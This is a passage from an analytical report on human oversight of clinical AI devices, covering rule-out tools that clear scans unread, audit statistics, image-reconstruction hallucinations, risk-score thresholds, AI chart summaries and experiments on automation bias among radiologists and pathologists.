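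Other trials have changed the number of readers in other ways. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging their results with MASAI's, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, for example, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and the pair found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. MASAI covered one country, one make of mammography machine and one AI system, and all its radiologists were at least moderately experienced.

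### Clearing cases that nobody reads

A rule-out device labels some cases normal so that they get less human review or none. In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, van Kolfschooten (2024) classifies ruling out cases with no human review as partial automation, because the system makes the diagnosis and a clinician sees only the borderline images.

Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, examine such a design for prostate cancer. A model uses a patient's MRI scan and clinical data to sort the case into one of three groups. Likely cancers and uncertain negatives go to a radiologist. When the model has high confidence that a case is negative, its output is the final diagnosis. The paper is a legal analysis of duties after a product's launch and contains no patient data, so it describes how the design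 would work but doesn't measure its performance. It cites an earlier estimate that AI triage of this kind could cut radiologists' prostate MRI workload by 12.5 percent.

Shojaei and colleagues want users to be able to override the model and send any case to a radiologist, for instance when the image is poor or new clinical information raises suspicion. They also want the system to log the original output and the reason for the change. These safeguards are useful, but someone other than the radiologist has to request the override, because the radiologist never receives the case. The MRI operator may notice that the patient moved during the scan, or the urologist may doubt a normal result. If the scan is sharp and the patient has no other warning signs, nobody has a reason to intervene, and the diagnosis gets no human oversight.

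Skin cancer services in England already use such a device. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyses close-up photographs of a skin lesion after a general practitioner has referred the patient. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* explains that if DERM labels the lesion benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent cancer pathway with advice to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes. If DERM labels it cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes the product as authorised to "independently make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight". When a hospital uses it that way, the patient is the person best able to catch a missed cancer, despite having just received a reassuring letter.

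NICE conditionally recommends DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence, and requires regular monitoring of the device's performance. An earlier draft proposed further research instead, and the committee noted data suggesting that automated DERM could misdiagnose 1 in 20 melanomas and wrongly discharge the patients. The final guidance was still in force after a review in March 2026.

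In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) describe a human check at their hospital trust in north-west England, where dermatologists looked at the images of every patient whom DERM would have discharged. In the first three months, the dermatologists reviewed 311 cases with an AI diagnosis, discharged 231 and called 80 patients in. Four patients whose lesions DERM had deemed benign turned out to have cancer. One had a squamous cell carcinoma and three had basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human validation may be premature. DERM may have missed more than four cancers, because the 231 discharged patients had no biopsy. But finding those four took 311 reviews and brought dozens of other patients in for an appointment.

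Oxipit sells a similar product for X-rays, ChestLink, which writes finished reports for chest X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence. Hardian Health, a consultancy whose clients include Oxipit, says in *Clinician in the AI Loop* that a human regularly audits a sample of the outputs. Blake reports that in September 2026 Vara obtained European certification for software that reports normal screening mammograms in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. MASAI provides little direct support for this use, because a radiologist read even the lowest-scoring mammograms.

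### Three unseen cancers and a sample of 300

A hospital might run a rule-out device on 10,000 screening examinations, of which 100 show a cancer. With a sensitivity of 97 percent, the device passes 97 cancers on to the radiologists and misses 3. If it clears 6,000 examinations, the 3 missed cancers are among them and no radiologist sees them. This is a good result by most standards, because a cleared patient's chance of having a cancer is 1 in 2,000, down from 1 in 100 before the test.

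Shojaei and colleagues suggest monitoring such a device by reading a random sample of the cleared cases. With three missed cancers among 6,000 cleared cases, a sample of 300 will contain 0.15 missed cancers on average, and about six in seven such audits will contain none. A much worse device would often pass the same audit.

| Sensitivity | Cancers among the 6,000 cleared cases | Average number in a sample of 300 | Chance that the sample contains none |
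|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 94% | 6 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 70% | 30 | 1.5 | 21% |

If an audit of 300 cases finds no cancer, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible miss rate at 3 in 300, or 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. One percent of 6,000 cases is 60 cancers, so a clean audit is compatible with a device that misses more than half of all cancers. This also assumes that the auditor recognises every cancer in the sample. An auditor with the sensitivity of the Danish first readers would find, on average, about 0.1 cancers per audit instead of 0.15.

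To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the three missed cancers, the hospital would have to read about 3,800 of the 6,000 cleared cases, which would undo most of the saving. Random audits of a few hundred cases are still worth doing because they can expose gross faults, such as an update that makes the software clear obviously abnormal scans. However, audits of that size can't establish whether a device misses 3 percent of cancers or 10 percent.

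To estimate the miss rate, a hospital has to follow up all cleared patients. It can match their records against a cancer registry and count the diagnoses over the next two years or so, much as the MASAI researchers counted interval cancers. Waiting for patients to come back to the same clinic is a weaker method. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports that no patient discharged after a DERM assessment had returned with the same lesion and a diagnosis of skin cancer. That is encouraging, but it does not count patients who went elsewhere or had not yet noticed a change. The dermatologists in Earnshaw's trust instead looked at the images straight away and found four cancers within three months.

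Registry follow-up is slow, so the hospital also needs earlier warnings. It can aim part of its audit at the cleared cases most likely to be misses, such as those that scored just below the operating threshold. If two of the three missed cancers were among the 600 cleared cases with the highest scores, a sample of 300 from that group would contain one cancer on average, nearly seven times as many as a random sample. Because such a sample exaggerates the overall miss rate, the hospital should report it separately. The hospital can also monitor the share of cases that the device clears. Over 10,000 examinations, chance alone will rarely move a clearance rate of 60 percent by more than one percentage point. A jump to 65 percent would mean that the patients, the scanner or the software had changed, and the hospital could see it long before a missed cancer was discovered.

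### The case for leaving some cases unread

Human readers also miss cancers, so the three unseen cancers look less bad compared with the readers hospitals have than with a perfect reader. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work in Germany as repetitive, with hundreds of images to interpret each week, most showing no sign of cancer, in programmes short of radiologists. Even with double reading, German screening detected only about 70 to 72 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Shojaei and colleagues doubt that hospitals can rely on vigilance as the main safeguard, because attention can decline under pressure to work faster.

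Staff shortages also leave cases unread where no AI is used. In 2023/24, general practitioners in England referred more than 650,000 people with suspected skin cancer, and 120,000 of them waited longer than the standard 28 days to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out. NHS England expects that DERM could discharge around 30 percent of cases. In a survey by Oxipit, which sells a product meant to reduce reporting backlogs, up to 68 percent of radiology practices had unreported examinations, and the backlogs were worst for chest X-rays. No clinician has seen the X-rays in these backlogs either, and some of them will show cancer.

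By a rough calculation, a rule-out device would have to improve human reading only slightly to make up for the cancers it misses. If two radiologists read all 10,000 examinations in the example with the Danish sensitivity of 73.9 percent, they find about 74 of the 100 cancers. If the device first clears 6,000 examinations, including 3 with cancer, the radiologists find about 72 of the remaining 97 at the same sensitivity. To find as many as before, they would need a sensitivity of 76.2 percent on the remaining 4,000 examinations, a gain of just over two percentage points. That seems attainable for people with less than half as many examinations to read, particularly as 1 in 41 would now show a cancer instead of 1 in 100. The loss would be smaller if the radiologists tended to miss the same cancers as the device.

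The calculation depends on what the hospital does with the time saved. If it cuts posts or takes on more patients, the radiologists may be as tired as before, and the two cancers will still be missed. Being cleared by mistake may also be worse than waiting, because a patient in a backlog knows she has no result and can press for one, while a patient with a normal report has less reason to return when a symptom appears.

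As a compromise, a clinician can look briefly at the cases a device would clear. In the trust that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, dermatologists could discharge 231 of the 311 patients from the images alone, so most of the appointments were still avoided. NICE estimates that a review by NHS staff adds £8.20 per referral, so 311 reviews would cost about £2,550, or £640 for each cancer found, excluding the additional appointments and biopsies. Dermatologists' time may matter more than money, however, and NICE's committee was uncertain in its draft whether a service that used DERM with a second read would gain any capacity. In radiology, a device whose results are checked this way may save even less time, because reading the image is most of the work.

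### Evidence that would justify clearing cases unseen

The most convincing evidence would come from a trial in which one group of patients gets normal reading and, in the other, the cases the AI clears go unread. The trial would need to be large, and researchers would have to follow everybody until missed cancers had time to surface. MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women and only just excluded a 20 percent rise in interval cancers. ScreenTrustCAD provides partial evidence. In that study, AI alone found about 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists did, but radiologists read the same examinations, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

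Before such a trial, a hospital can run the device silently, recording which cases it would clear while radiologists continue to read all of them. Measuring a sensitivity of 97 percent to within two percentage points takes about 280 cancers, or 28,000 examinations if 1 in 100 shows a cancer. Finding enough cancers takes longer for smaller groups of patients. Most of the evidence on DERM comes from people with white skin, so NICE requires a human review for people with black or brown skin while more data come in.

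NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting DERM with a second read and to move to autonomous use once they have "local confidence", but it does not specify how many cases they should review first. A few hundred reviews can reveal a serious problem. If dermatologists catch a missed cancer in 1 of every 78 reviews, as in Earnshaw's trust, 300 reviews will almost certainly find at least one. If the rate is 1 in 2,000, 300 reviews will probably find none, and the hospital will have learned only that the problem is not severe.

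How serious the misses are should count as well as how many there are. Finding three slow-growing skin cancers a year late does much less harm than missing three melanomas, and developers of a device that clears cases without a clinician seeing them should have to show which kind it misses. The fair comparison is with the service patients would otherwise get, including its delays and tired readers, so a device could be justified in a hospital with a six-month backlog but not in one that reads every scan the same day.

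A hospital also needs to be able to go back to reading examinations without the device. Shojaei and colleagues describe a site that temporarily disables its rule-out pathway because the device has begun to miss more cancers under one scanner setting. In the example above, switching the device off would return 6,000 examinations to the radiologists, and a hospital that had already cut those radiologists' posts would have nobody to read them.

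## Devices that produce the evidence a clinician reads

Even a radiologist who reads every scan depends on software for what each scan shows. Some devices turn a scanner's raw measurements into an image or outline a tumour on the image. Others estimate a patient's risk or condense a long record into a paragraph. These devices can settle a question before anyone interprets the evidence, even if they don't propose a diagnosis. A clinician's ability to notice an error depends on whether the original data still exist and how much work it takes to compare them with the output.

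| Device | What goes in | What comes out | Original data | Checking against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | Raw scanner measurements | An image | Available only if the hospital keeps them, and incomplete after a shortened scan | Needs a conventional image, sometimes a second scan |
| Measurement and outlining | An image | A contour or a number | On the screen | Easy for a visible border, hard for a computed one |
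| Opaque risk score | Heart tracings, images or test results | A probability | In the record | The clinician can read the data but not the pattern |
| Record summary | Clinical notes | A short text | In the record | Feasible, but takes the time the summary should save |

### Images that software reconstructs

An MRI scan is faster if the scanner takes fewer measurements, but then more than one image fits the measurements. For example, if a scanner measured only the sum of two pixels and got 10, the pixels could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. A deep-learning program chooses the answer that best matches its training images. If equal pixels were much more common in those images, it returns 5 and 5, and if the true values were 9 and 1, a real bright spot disappears. With different training images, it could add a spot that isn't there. Researchers call such plausible errors hallucinations.

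The same thing can happen with real anatomy. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), researchers added blood vessels to brain MRI scans, or removed them, in ways that hardly changed the measurements of a shortened scan. A program that receives only those measurements cannot determine whether the vessel exists.

*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes an error by Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial reconstruction tool from Siemens Healthineers. Bosbach and colleagues scanned a 30-year-old man's hip twice, conventionally in about three minutes and with the tool in two. The conventional images showed an intact joint, while the faster ones showed damaged cartilage coming away. The false damage ran through at least 11 consecutive images, so a radiologist who checked the neighbouring images would have seen it there too. This is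 a single case, and Bosbach and colleagues assumed the conventional images were correct, although the faster series had finer resolution.

FDA scientists have counted hallucinations in images restored by research software. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took brain scans of four children, kept a third of the measurements and had a neural network restore the images. They divided the restored images into 196 patches and compared each with the same patch from a complete scan at increasingly fine levels of detail. They flagged a patch if the two stopped matching while the detail was still too coarse.

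| Reconstruction | Share of measurements used | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | All | 2 |
| Conventional | One third | 60 |
| Mathematical method without AI | One third | 42 |
| Neural network | One third | 43 |

The network repaired some of the damage from the missing measurements, but no more than the older mathematical method did. The scientists reviewed the flagged patches with a medical officer and found an anomaly in nearly all of them, such as a missing fold in the brain's surface. The test was hard because the network had learned from adult scans. Still, its images looked good and scored 0.93 on a standard similarity measure, compared with 0.96 for the complete scans.

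A clean image can also hide how little the scanner measured. Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, scanned 44 cancer patients at three radiation doses. At about a third of the usual dose, the AI images had less noise than conventional images at full dose. Yet the two radiologists found only 45.1 percent of the lesions up to 10 mm across on the AI images, compared with 79.4 percent on the conventional ones. The loss came from the lower dose rather than the AI, since the radiologists detected about as many lesions with either method at the same dose. But the AI removed the graininess that might have alerted them to the weaker scan. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, warn that readers can overestimate how much such images can tell them.

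A better-looking image can mislead even when the scanner has taken all its measurements. In *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), four readers looked for early strokes in 100 patients, half of whom had one. All four preferred the AI images. The two trainees were more accurate with them than with conventional images, but the two specialists were less accurate. The specialists' chance of rating a random stroke patient as more suspicious than a random patient without a stroke fell from 91.1 to 85.7 percent. One specialist rated 11 of the 50 patients without a new stroke as probable strokes, up from 3 with conventional images. Kim and colleagues suspect that the AI made old damage more conspicuous, and advise experienced readers to look at the conventional images too.

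That advice is easy to follow when the software only cleans up a complete scan, because the hospital can produce images with and without it from the same data. A shortened or low-dose scan doesn't allow this comparison. Granstedt and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to identify every hallucination without a reference image. Here only another scan could provide one, so clinicians cannot check the software's output without it.

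Fast scanning can still be a good idea despite these errors. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* reports no clear case of hidden disease in routine examinations of the nervous system, and shorter scans let a hospital examine more patients. Some staff at the hospital in that paper still prefer to combine fast and conventional images, which seems sensible, at least where a small finding would change treatment.

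### Outlines and measurements

Before radiotherapy, somebody has to outline the tumour and nearby organs, because the outlines determine where the radiation goes. Software can now draw them on the scan. The image stays visible underneath, so a doctor can see when a line cuts through the bladder. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* reports that some errors, such as an outline that stops a few slices too early, are easy to correct. The usual accuracy scores can miss more serious errors. In one patient with a partly collapsed lung, the lung outline scored well, but the reviewers rated it a failure.

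The outline of the area to be treated is harder to check than the outline of an organ. As *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* explains, this area includes tissue around the tumour where microscopic cancer may have spread, so it has no strict anatomical border. Careful doctors will draw it differently, and the scan cannot show which outline is right. The paper also cites evidence that doctors' outlines of pelvic structures tend to differ less when they start from an AI outline, which suggests that they follow it. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* also found closer agreement between physicians. Agreement is an advantage if the shared outline is good, but if it leaves out a strip of tissue that contains cancer cells, several doctors may leave out the same strip, and a second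 opinion becomes less useful.

Some software measures regions that a doctor couldn't outline by eye. In a stroke, for example, it can follow a contrast agent through the brain and calculate the size of the core, the tissue that is probably beyond rescue. According to *Understanding CT Perfusion in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, the program RAPID counts tissue as core when its blood flow is below 30 percent of normal, while a program from Olea has used 25 percent. On the same map of blood flow, the lower limit can't give a larger core. But the programs also calculate the map differently, so a physician can't convert one program's volume into the other's.

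Such a difference can change treatment. *Imaging-to-recanalization delay influences perfusion CT threshold calibration for follow-up infarct volume estimation* notes that early trials of clot removal excluded patients using limits such as a core of 70 mL. If one hospital's program measured 75 mL and another's measured 60 mL in the same man, he would have qualified for the procedure only at the second hospital. The physician can look at the coloured map, but she cannot measure blood flow by eye. The paper adds that the software may substantially overestimate the final damage in some patients, particularly soon after the stroke. *Ct-Perfusion Absolute Ghost Infarct Core Is a Rare Phenomenon* reports that the most extreme version of this error, a core that later turns out not to exist, is rare.

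### Risk scores from patterns no clinician can see

Suppose a program analyses an ordinary heart tracing and reports a 7 percent chance that the patient's heart pumps weakly. The cardiologist can still look at the tracing, but it looks normal to her. The handbook *Software as a Medical Device: Regulatory and Market Access Implications* notes that AI may use patterns that are "not articulable in human language". If the program did so here, studying the tracing for longer will not help her check the result.

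The cardiologist can't check the reasoning behind the score, but she can order an ultrasound scan, which shows directly how well the heart pumps. She will do this mostly for patients with high scores, so falsely low scores tend to go unchecked. The ultrasound also cannot show that a score of 7 percent was wrong, because a patient with that score may or may not have a weak heart. Testing the score requires a group of patients, so a hospital can do it but a cardiologist with one patient cannot. The score is well calibrated if it matches the actual rate of weak hearts at every level. For example, about 70 of 1,000 patients with a score of 7 percent should turn out to have one.

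An opaque score is also hard to combine with what the cardiologist already knows. If her patient has been short of breath for a month, she might want to raise the estimate. She would be right to do so if the tracing shows no sign of the cause, but if the program has already picked it up, she would be counting the same evidence twice. If the score simply added points for age and blood pressure, she could look up what it includes.

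### Summaries that leave things out

Medical records have become so long that physicians spend more than five minutes reviewing one patient's chart, according to research cited by Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. Kahl and colleagues tested a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, that passes selected notes to a language model and returns a summary. In August and September 2024, ten physicians tried it on recent patient records and wrote comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments and counted 71 positive remarks, 46 reports of missing information and 5 of invented or wrong information. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. Another described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate when, according to the physician's comment,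 the cardiology note had called it severe.

These counts include only what physicians noticed, so they are not error rates. A physician who hasn't read the notes is unlikely to notice an omission, so the true number of omissions may well be higher. The language model was also old, a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only a few thousand words at a time. Current models can take in far more, which should help with the 27 comments about that limit. It will not prevent every omission, because the model left out the transplant assessment even though it had received the note containing it.

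*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, cited by Kahl and colleagues, reports that 47 percent of 100 model-drafted summaries left out clinically relevant information. It also lists invented details, such as follow-up appointments that were not in the original note. A subtler error appears in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, where a model summarising calls about heart attack patients several times recorded a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. A hospital that trusts such a summary might withhold a drug the patient still needs.

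A physician can check an invented diagnosis by searching the record for it, but she has no search term for an omission, so she has to read the notes. At five minutes per patient, that takes an hour and forty minutes for twenty patients, and this reading is the work the tool was supposed to save. Links from each sentence to its source would make inventions easier to catch but would not reveal omissions. Oversight is therefore possible but likely to be impaired, and in an emergency there may be no time for it. Kahl and colleagues recommend using summaries as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reading the chart. Tired doctors also leave things out, so a fair test would also score clinicians' own summaries against the full record, as *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* does for newborns in intensive care.

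### The value judgement in an operating threshold

The best operating threshold for a risk score depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, through worry and unnecessary tests, and a missed case does 19. If a patient's risk is p, an alert does (1 − p) × 1 units of harm on average, because it is a false alarm only if she is healthy. Silence does p × 19. The alert is the better choice when p × 19 is larger than 1 − p, which is true when p is above 1/20, or 5 percent. In general,

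best cut-off = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is only 9 times worse than a false alarm, the best cut-off is 1/10, or 10 percent. A patient with an estimated risk of 7 percent then gets an alert under the first ratio but not the second. Among 100 such patients, 7 have the disease. Alerting for all of them causes 93 units of harm, one per false alarm. Giving no alerts causes 133 units if a miss is 19 times worse, and 63 if it is 9 times worse. The formula assumes that the estimated risk is correct and that an alert prevents all the harm of a miss, which is optimistic.

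Whether the ratio should be 9 or 19 depends on how much people mind an unnecessary biopsy compared with a late diagnosis. Patients disagree about that, and no accuracy study can establish the right ratio. The manufacturer often chooses the threshold during development, perhaps to reach a target sensitivity, and may never have written down a ratio. But every threshold implies one. With an alert threshold of 2 percent, for example, a miss counts as 49 times worse than a false alarm.

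The implied ratio can also change without anyone changing the device. Suppose a developer sets the cut-off at the score that corresponds to a 5 percent risk in an emergency department where 5 percent of patients have the disease. An outpatient clinic where 1 percent of patients have it then installs the device with the same cut-off. If the software scores sick and healthy people the same way in both places, that score corresponds to a 1 percent risk in the clinic. The clinic is then in effect treating a miss as 99 times worse than a false alarm, but its staff will probably notice only that the device raises too many alerts.

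If a device shows only "no alert", the clinician cannot tell whether her patient's risk was 0.1 percent or 4.9 percent. Showing the risk itself lets her apply her own judgement. After the 70 mL limit in stroke was set, large trials established that clot removal also benefits patients with larger areas of damage. Physicians could act on that evidence at once if their software reported the volume, but would have had to wait for an update if it reported only "not eligible".

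If each doctor set the threshold, the same patient might get an alert from one doctor's device but not from another's, and the manufacturer's accuracy figures would no longer describe the device in use. It would be better for a hospital to agree on a ratio with patients' representatives, publish it and display the risk next to the alert. A doctor could then depart from the ratio for a patient who would rather accept a small risk than another biopsy.

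### The comparison with laboratory instruments

Physicians have always relied on instruments they cannot inspect. A doctor who treats a patient for high potassium has not watched the analyser measure it and probably couldn't explain its electronics, but nobody calls this a failure of oversight. Human intervention can also make results worse. According to the handbook on medical software, the FDA requires the makers of one application for reading qPCR, a genetic laboratory test, to prevent laboratory staff from intervening, because the software is more precise and reliable alone than with a human intervening.

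The doctor can trust the potassium result because the laboratory regularly tests the analyser on control samples, whose potassium concentration it already knows. If a result looks odd, the doctor can also send a second sample. These checks work because blood has a true potassium concentration whether or not anyone measures it, and because an analyser that is accurate on control samples will usually be accurate on patients' blood.

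Some AI devices can pass similar tests. *External phantom-based validation of a deep-learning network* examined software that improves PET scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The researchers scanned a body-shaped container holding spheres of known radioactivity, for durations from 5 seconds to 15 minutes. Such a test can show whether the software reports the right amount of tracer. A good standard and regular checks also address most of the concern about measurements of an organ's volume.

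Tests on simple objects don't show whether a neural network will reconstruct a patient's image accurately. Kc and colleagues point out that test objects contain simple shapes such as discs and wires, and that the usual measurements assume a linear system. With linear processing, the output for a complicated image is the sum of the outputs for its parts, so a test on simple shapes predicts what will happen with a patient. Neural networks are nonlinear, so one may reproduce a disc perfectly and still turn one loop of bowel into two, as a network did in their CT experiments.

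The comparison is even weaker when the output is an interpretation. A patient's record has no single correct summary that could serve as a control sample, because an emergency doctor and a family doctor need different information from it. A hospital can compare a summary, or the outline of a treatment area, with experts' versions, but this measures agreement with the experts, who may be wrong.

A risk score falls between these cases. If a hospital regularly confirms that about 70 in 1,000 patients with a score of 7 percent have the disease, it matters much less that nobody can see the pattern behind the score. Choosing the cut-off is still a value judgement, however well calibrated the score is. Laboratory reports usually print the potassium value beside the normal range, so a physician can decide that a slightly high value doesn't matter for a particular patient. She can't do that if a device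 reports only whether the risk has passed the cut-off.

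## Devices that propose a diagnosis or treatment first

Many devices now go beyond reporting a measurement, such as a potassium value, and propose a category for a mammogram, a diagnosis or a treatment. The clinician can usually still check the proposal, because she has the case and usually the evidence too, but seeing an answer before she judges the evidence may well impair her oversight. Researchers have tested how well clinicians handle this by planting wrong suggestions or by using software that makes its own mistakes.

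### Anchoring and the two errors of automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Suppose a pathologist looks at a tissue sample and estimates that 20 percent of its cells are tumour cells. Software then gives a figure of 40 percent, and she settles on 30. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common measure of such shifts:

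weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

In this case the weight is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the software, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its figure.

A weight of 0.5 can be reasonable. If the software is about as accurate as the pathologist and makes different mistakes, the average of their estimates will usually be closer to the truth than either alone. But one common method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells. If the true figure is 20 percent, her revised estimate lets an unsuitable sample through, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. If she had seen the software's figure first, she would have had no estimate of her own to compare it with, so nobody could tell how much it had influenced her.

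Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A clinician makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, for example by recalling a healthy patient because the software rated the mammogram as suspicious. She makes an error of omission when she misses something because the software did not flag it. Nothing on the screen then prompts her to look again, as with the missed bleeds in the head-scan example.

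### The 2023 mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on wrong suggestions, conducted in Germany. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

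| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so experience made a visible difference only when the system was wrong. In those cases, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean more unnecessary recalls and biopsies.

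These figures are alarming, but they do not measure how much harm a real product would do. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI system, and 30 percent of the later ones were wrong. A rating also counted as wrong if it missed the exact category, even though neighbouring categories sometimes lead to the same care. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 percent of the mammograms correctly by themselves, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have rated only 40 percent correctly, the gain was 40 points and the loss was 20.

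### Later experiments on wrong advice

A newer mammography experiment did include unaided reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the work, which Filippo Pesapane led at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 examinations without AI, then with it. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 percent of the AI's ratings by one category to keep the errors plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases with altered ratings (36.1 percent).

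Rosbach and colleagues used real software errors instead. In their experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI tool that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In about 7 percent of the estimates made with AI, or roughly 40 out of 560, an expert who had first been on the correct side of the 25 percent limit moved to the wrong side after wrong advice. Some of these switches would probably have happened without AI, because pathologists' estimates vary, but nobody repeated the task unaided, so it is unclear how many. Overall, the experts were more accurate with the tool.

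Half of the images came with a time limit. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the estimates that followed them less accurate, and the experts relied more on the software in general. Overall, the AI's figure counted almost as much toward the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. More experienced pathologists relied on it less.

Similar effects appear outside the specialties that work mainly with images. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses whether photographs of wounds showed maceration, skin damage caused by moisture. The odds of a correct answer were ten times higher with a correct AI recommendation than with a wrong one. For example, a nurse who was right 50 percent of the time with wrong advice (odds of 1 to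 1) would be right 91 percent of the time with correct advice (odds of 10 to 1). The correctness of the advice mattered more than participants' experience or qualifications, and how much they said they trusted AI made no significant difference. An earlier account of the wound images by Kücking et al., *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, adds that nobody had told the participants the recommendations could be wrong.

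Knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough protection, though. The randomised trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received erroneous advice from a language model with others who received error-free advice. All had trained in the use of AI and could choose whether to consult the model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the errors misled physicians despite this training. Since both groups had a model to consult, the trial can't show whether they would have done better without one.

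*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) distinguishes between doctors following an AI's wrong suggestion and making the same mistake independently. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctors could see them in only some of the consultations. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8 percent of cases if they could see the suggestion. It also did so in 38.8 percent of cases if they could not, when they had made the mistake independently. Seeing the suggestion could therefore account for only the difference of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

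The assistant also helped the doctors, who listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with it and 62.3 percent without it. This gain may not carry over to ordinary practice, because the cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors had no other reference tools, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

### Missing what the software did not flag

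Errors of omission are harder to study with planted suggestions, because researchers need cases of disease that a real tool has missed. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten experienced readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial product. The set included 14 cancers that the product had missed. A typical reader found ten of these without AI and five or six with it, as median sensitivity fell from 71 percent to 39 percent. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images when using AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

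Readers cleared more normal mammograms with AI even when the software raised false alarms. On 14 normal mammograms that it had flagged, they correctly cleared 39 percent with AI, up from 21 percent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' conclusion that developers should give priority to avoiding missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. Lowering the operating threshold would reduce the software's misses but put more marks on the images. Median reading time was 25 seconds without marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

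The readers may instead have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain why they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. The eye-tracking data favour automation bias, but the change in gaze is small. The set also contained far more cancers missed by the product (14 of 40) than a reader would meet in practice.

Radiologists in actual screening sometimes trust AI too little. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, software acted as a third reader beside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled 4.6 percent of the women flagged only by the software and 14.2 percent of those flagged only by one radiologist, although the software identified cancers at a higher rate. This is fairly consistent with the Nottingham results. Readers may discount the software's warnings but still be reassured when it gives none, which would be worst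 for patients whose cancer it misses.

### Why the estimates differ

The experiments produced very different figures partly because they counted different things.

| Experiment | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% to 45.5% |
| AuntMinnieEurope, on Pesapane's readers | Wrong suggestions that readers followed | 36.1% |
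| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct answers reversed after wrong advice, as a share of all answers with AI | About 7% |
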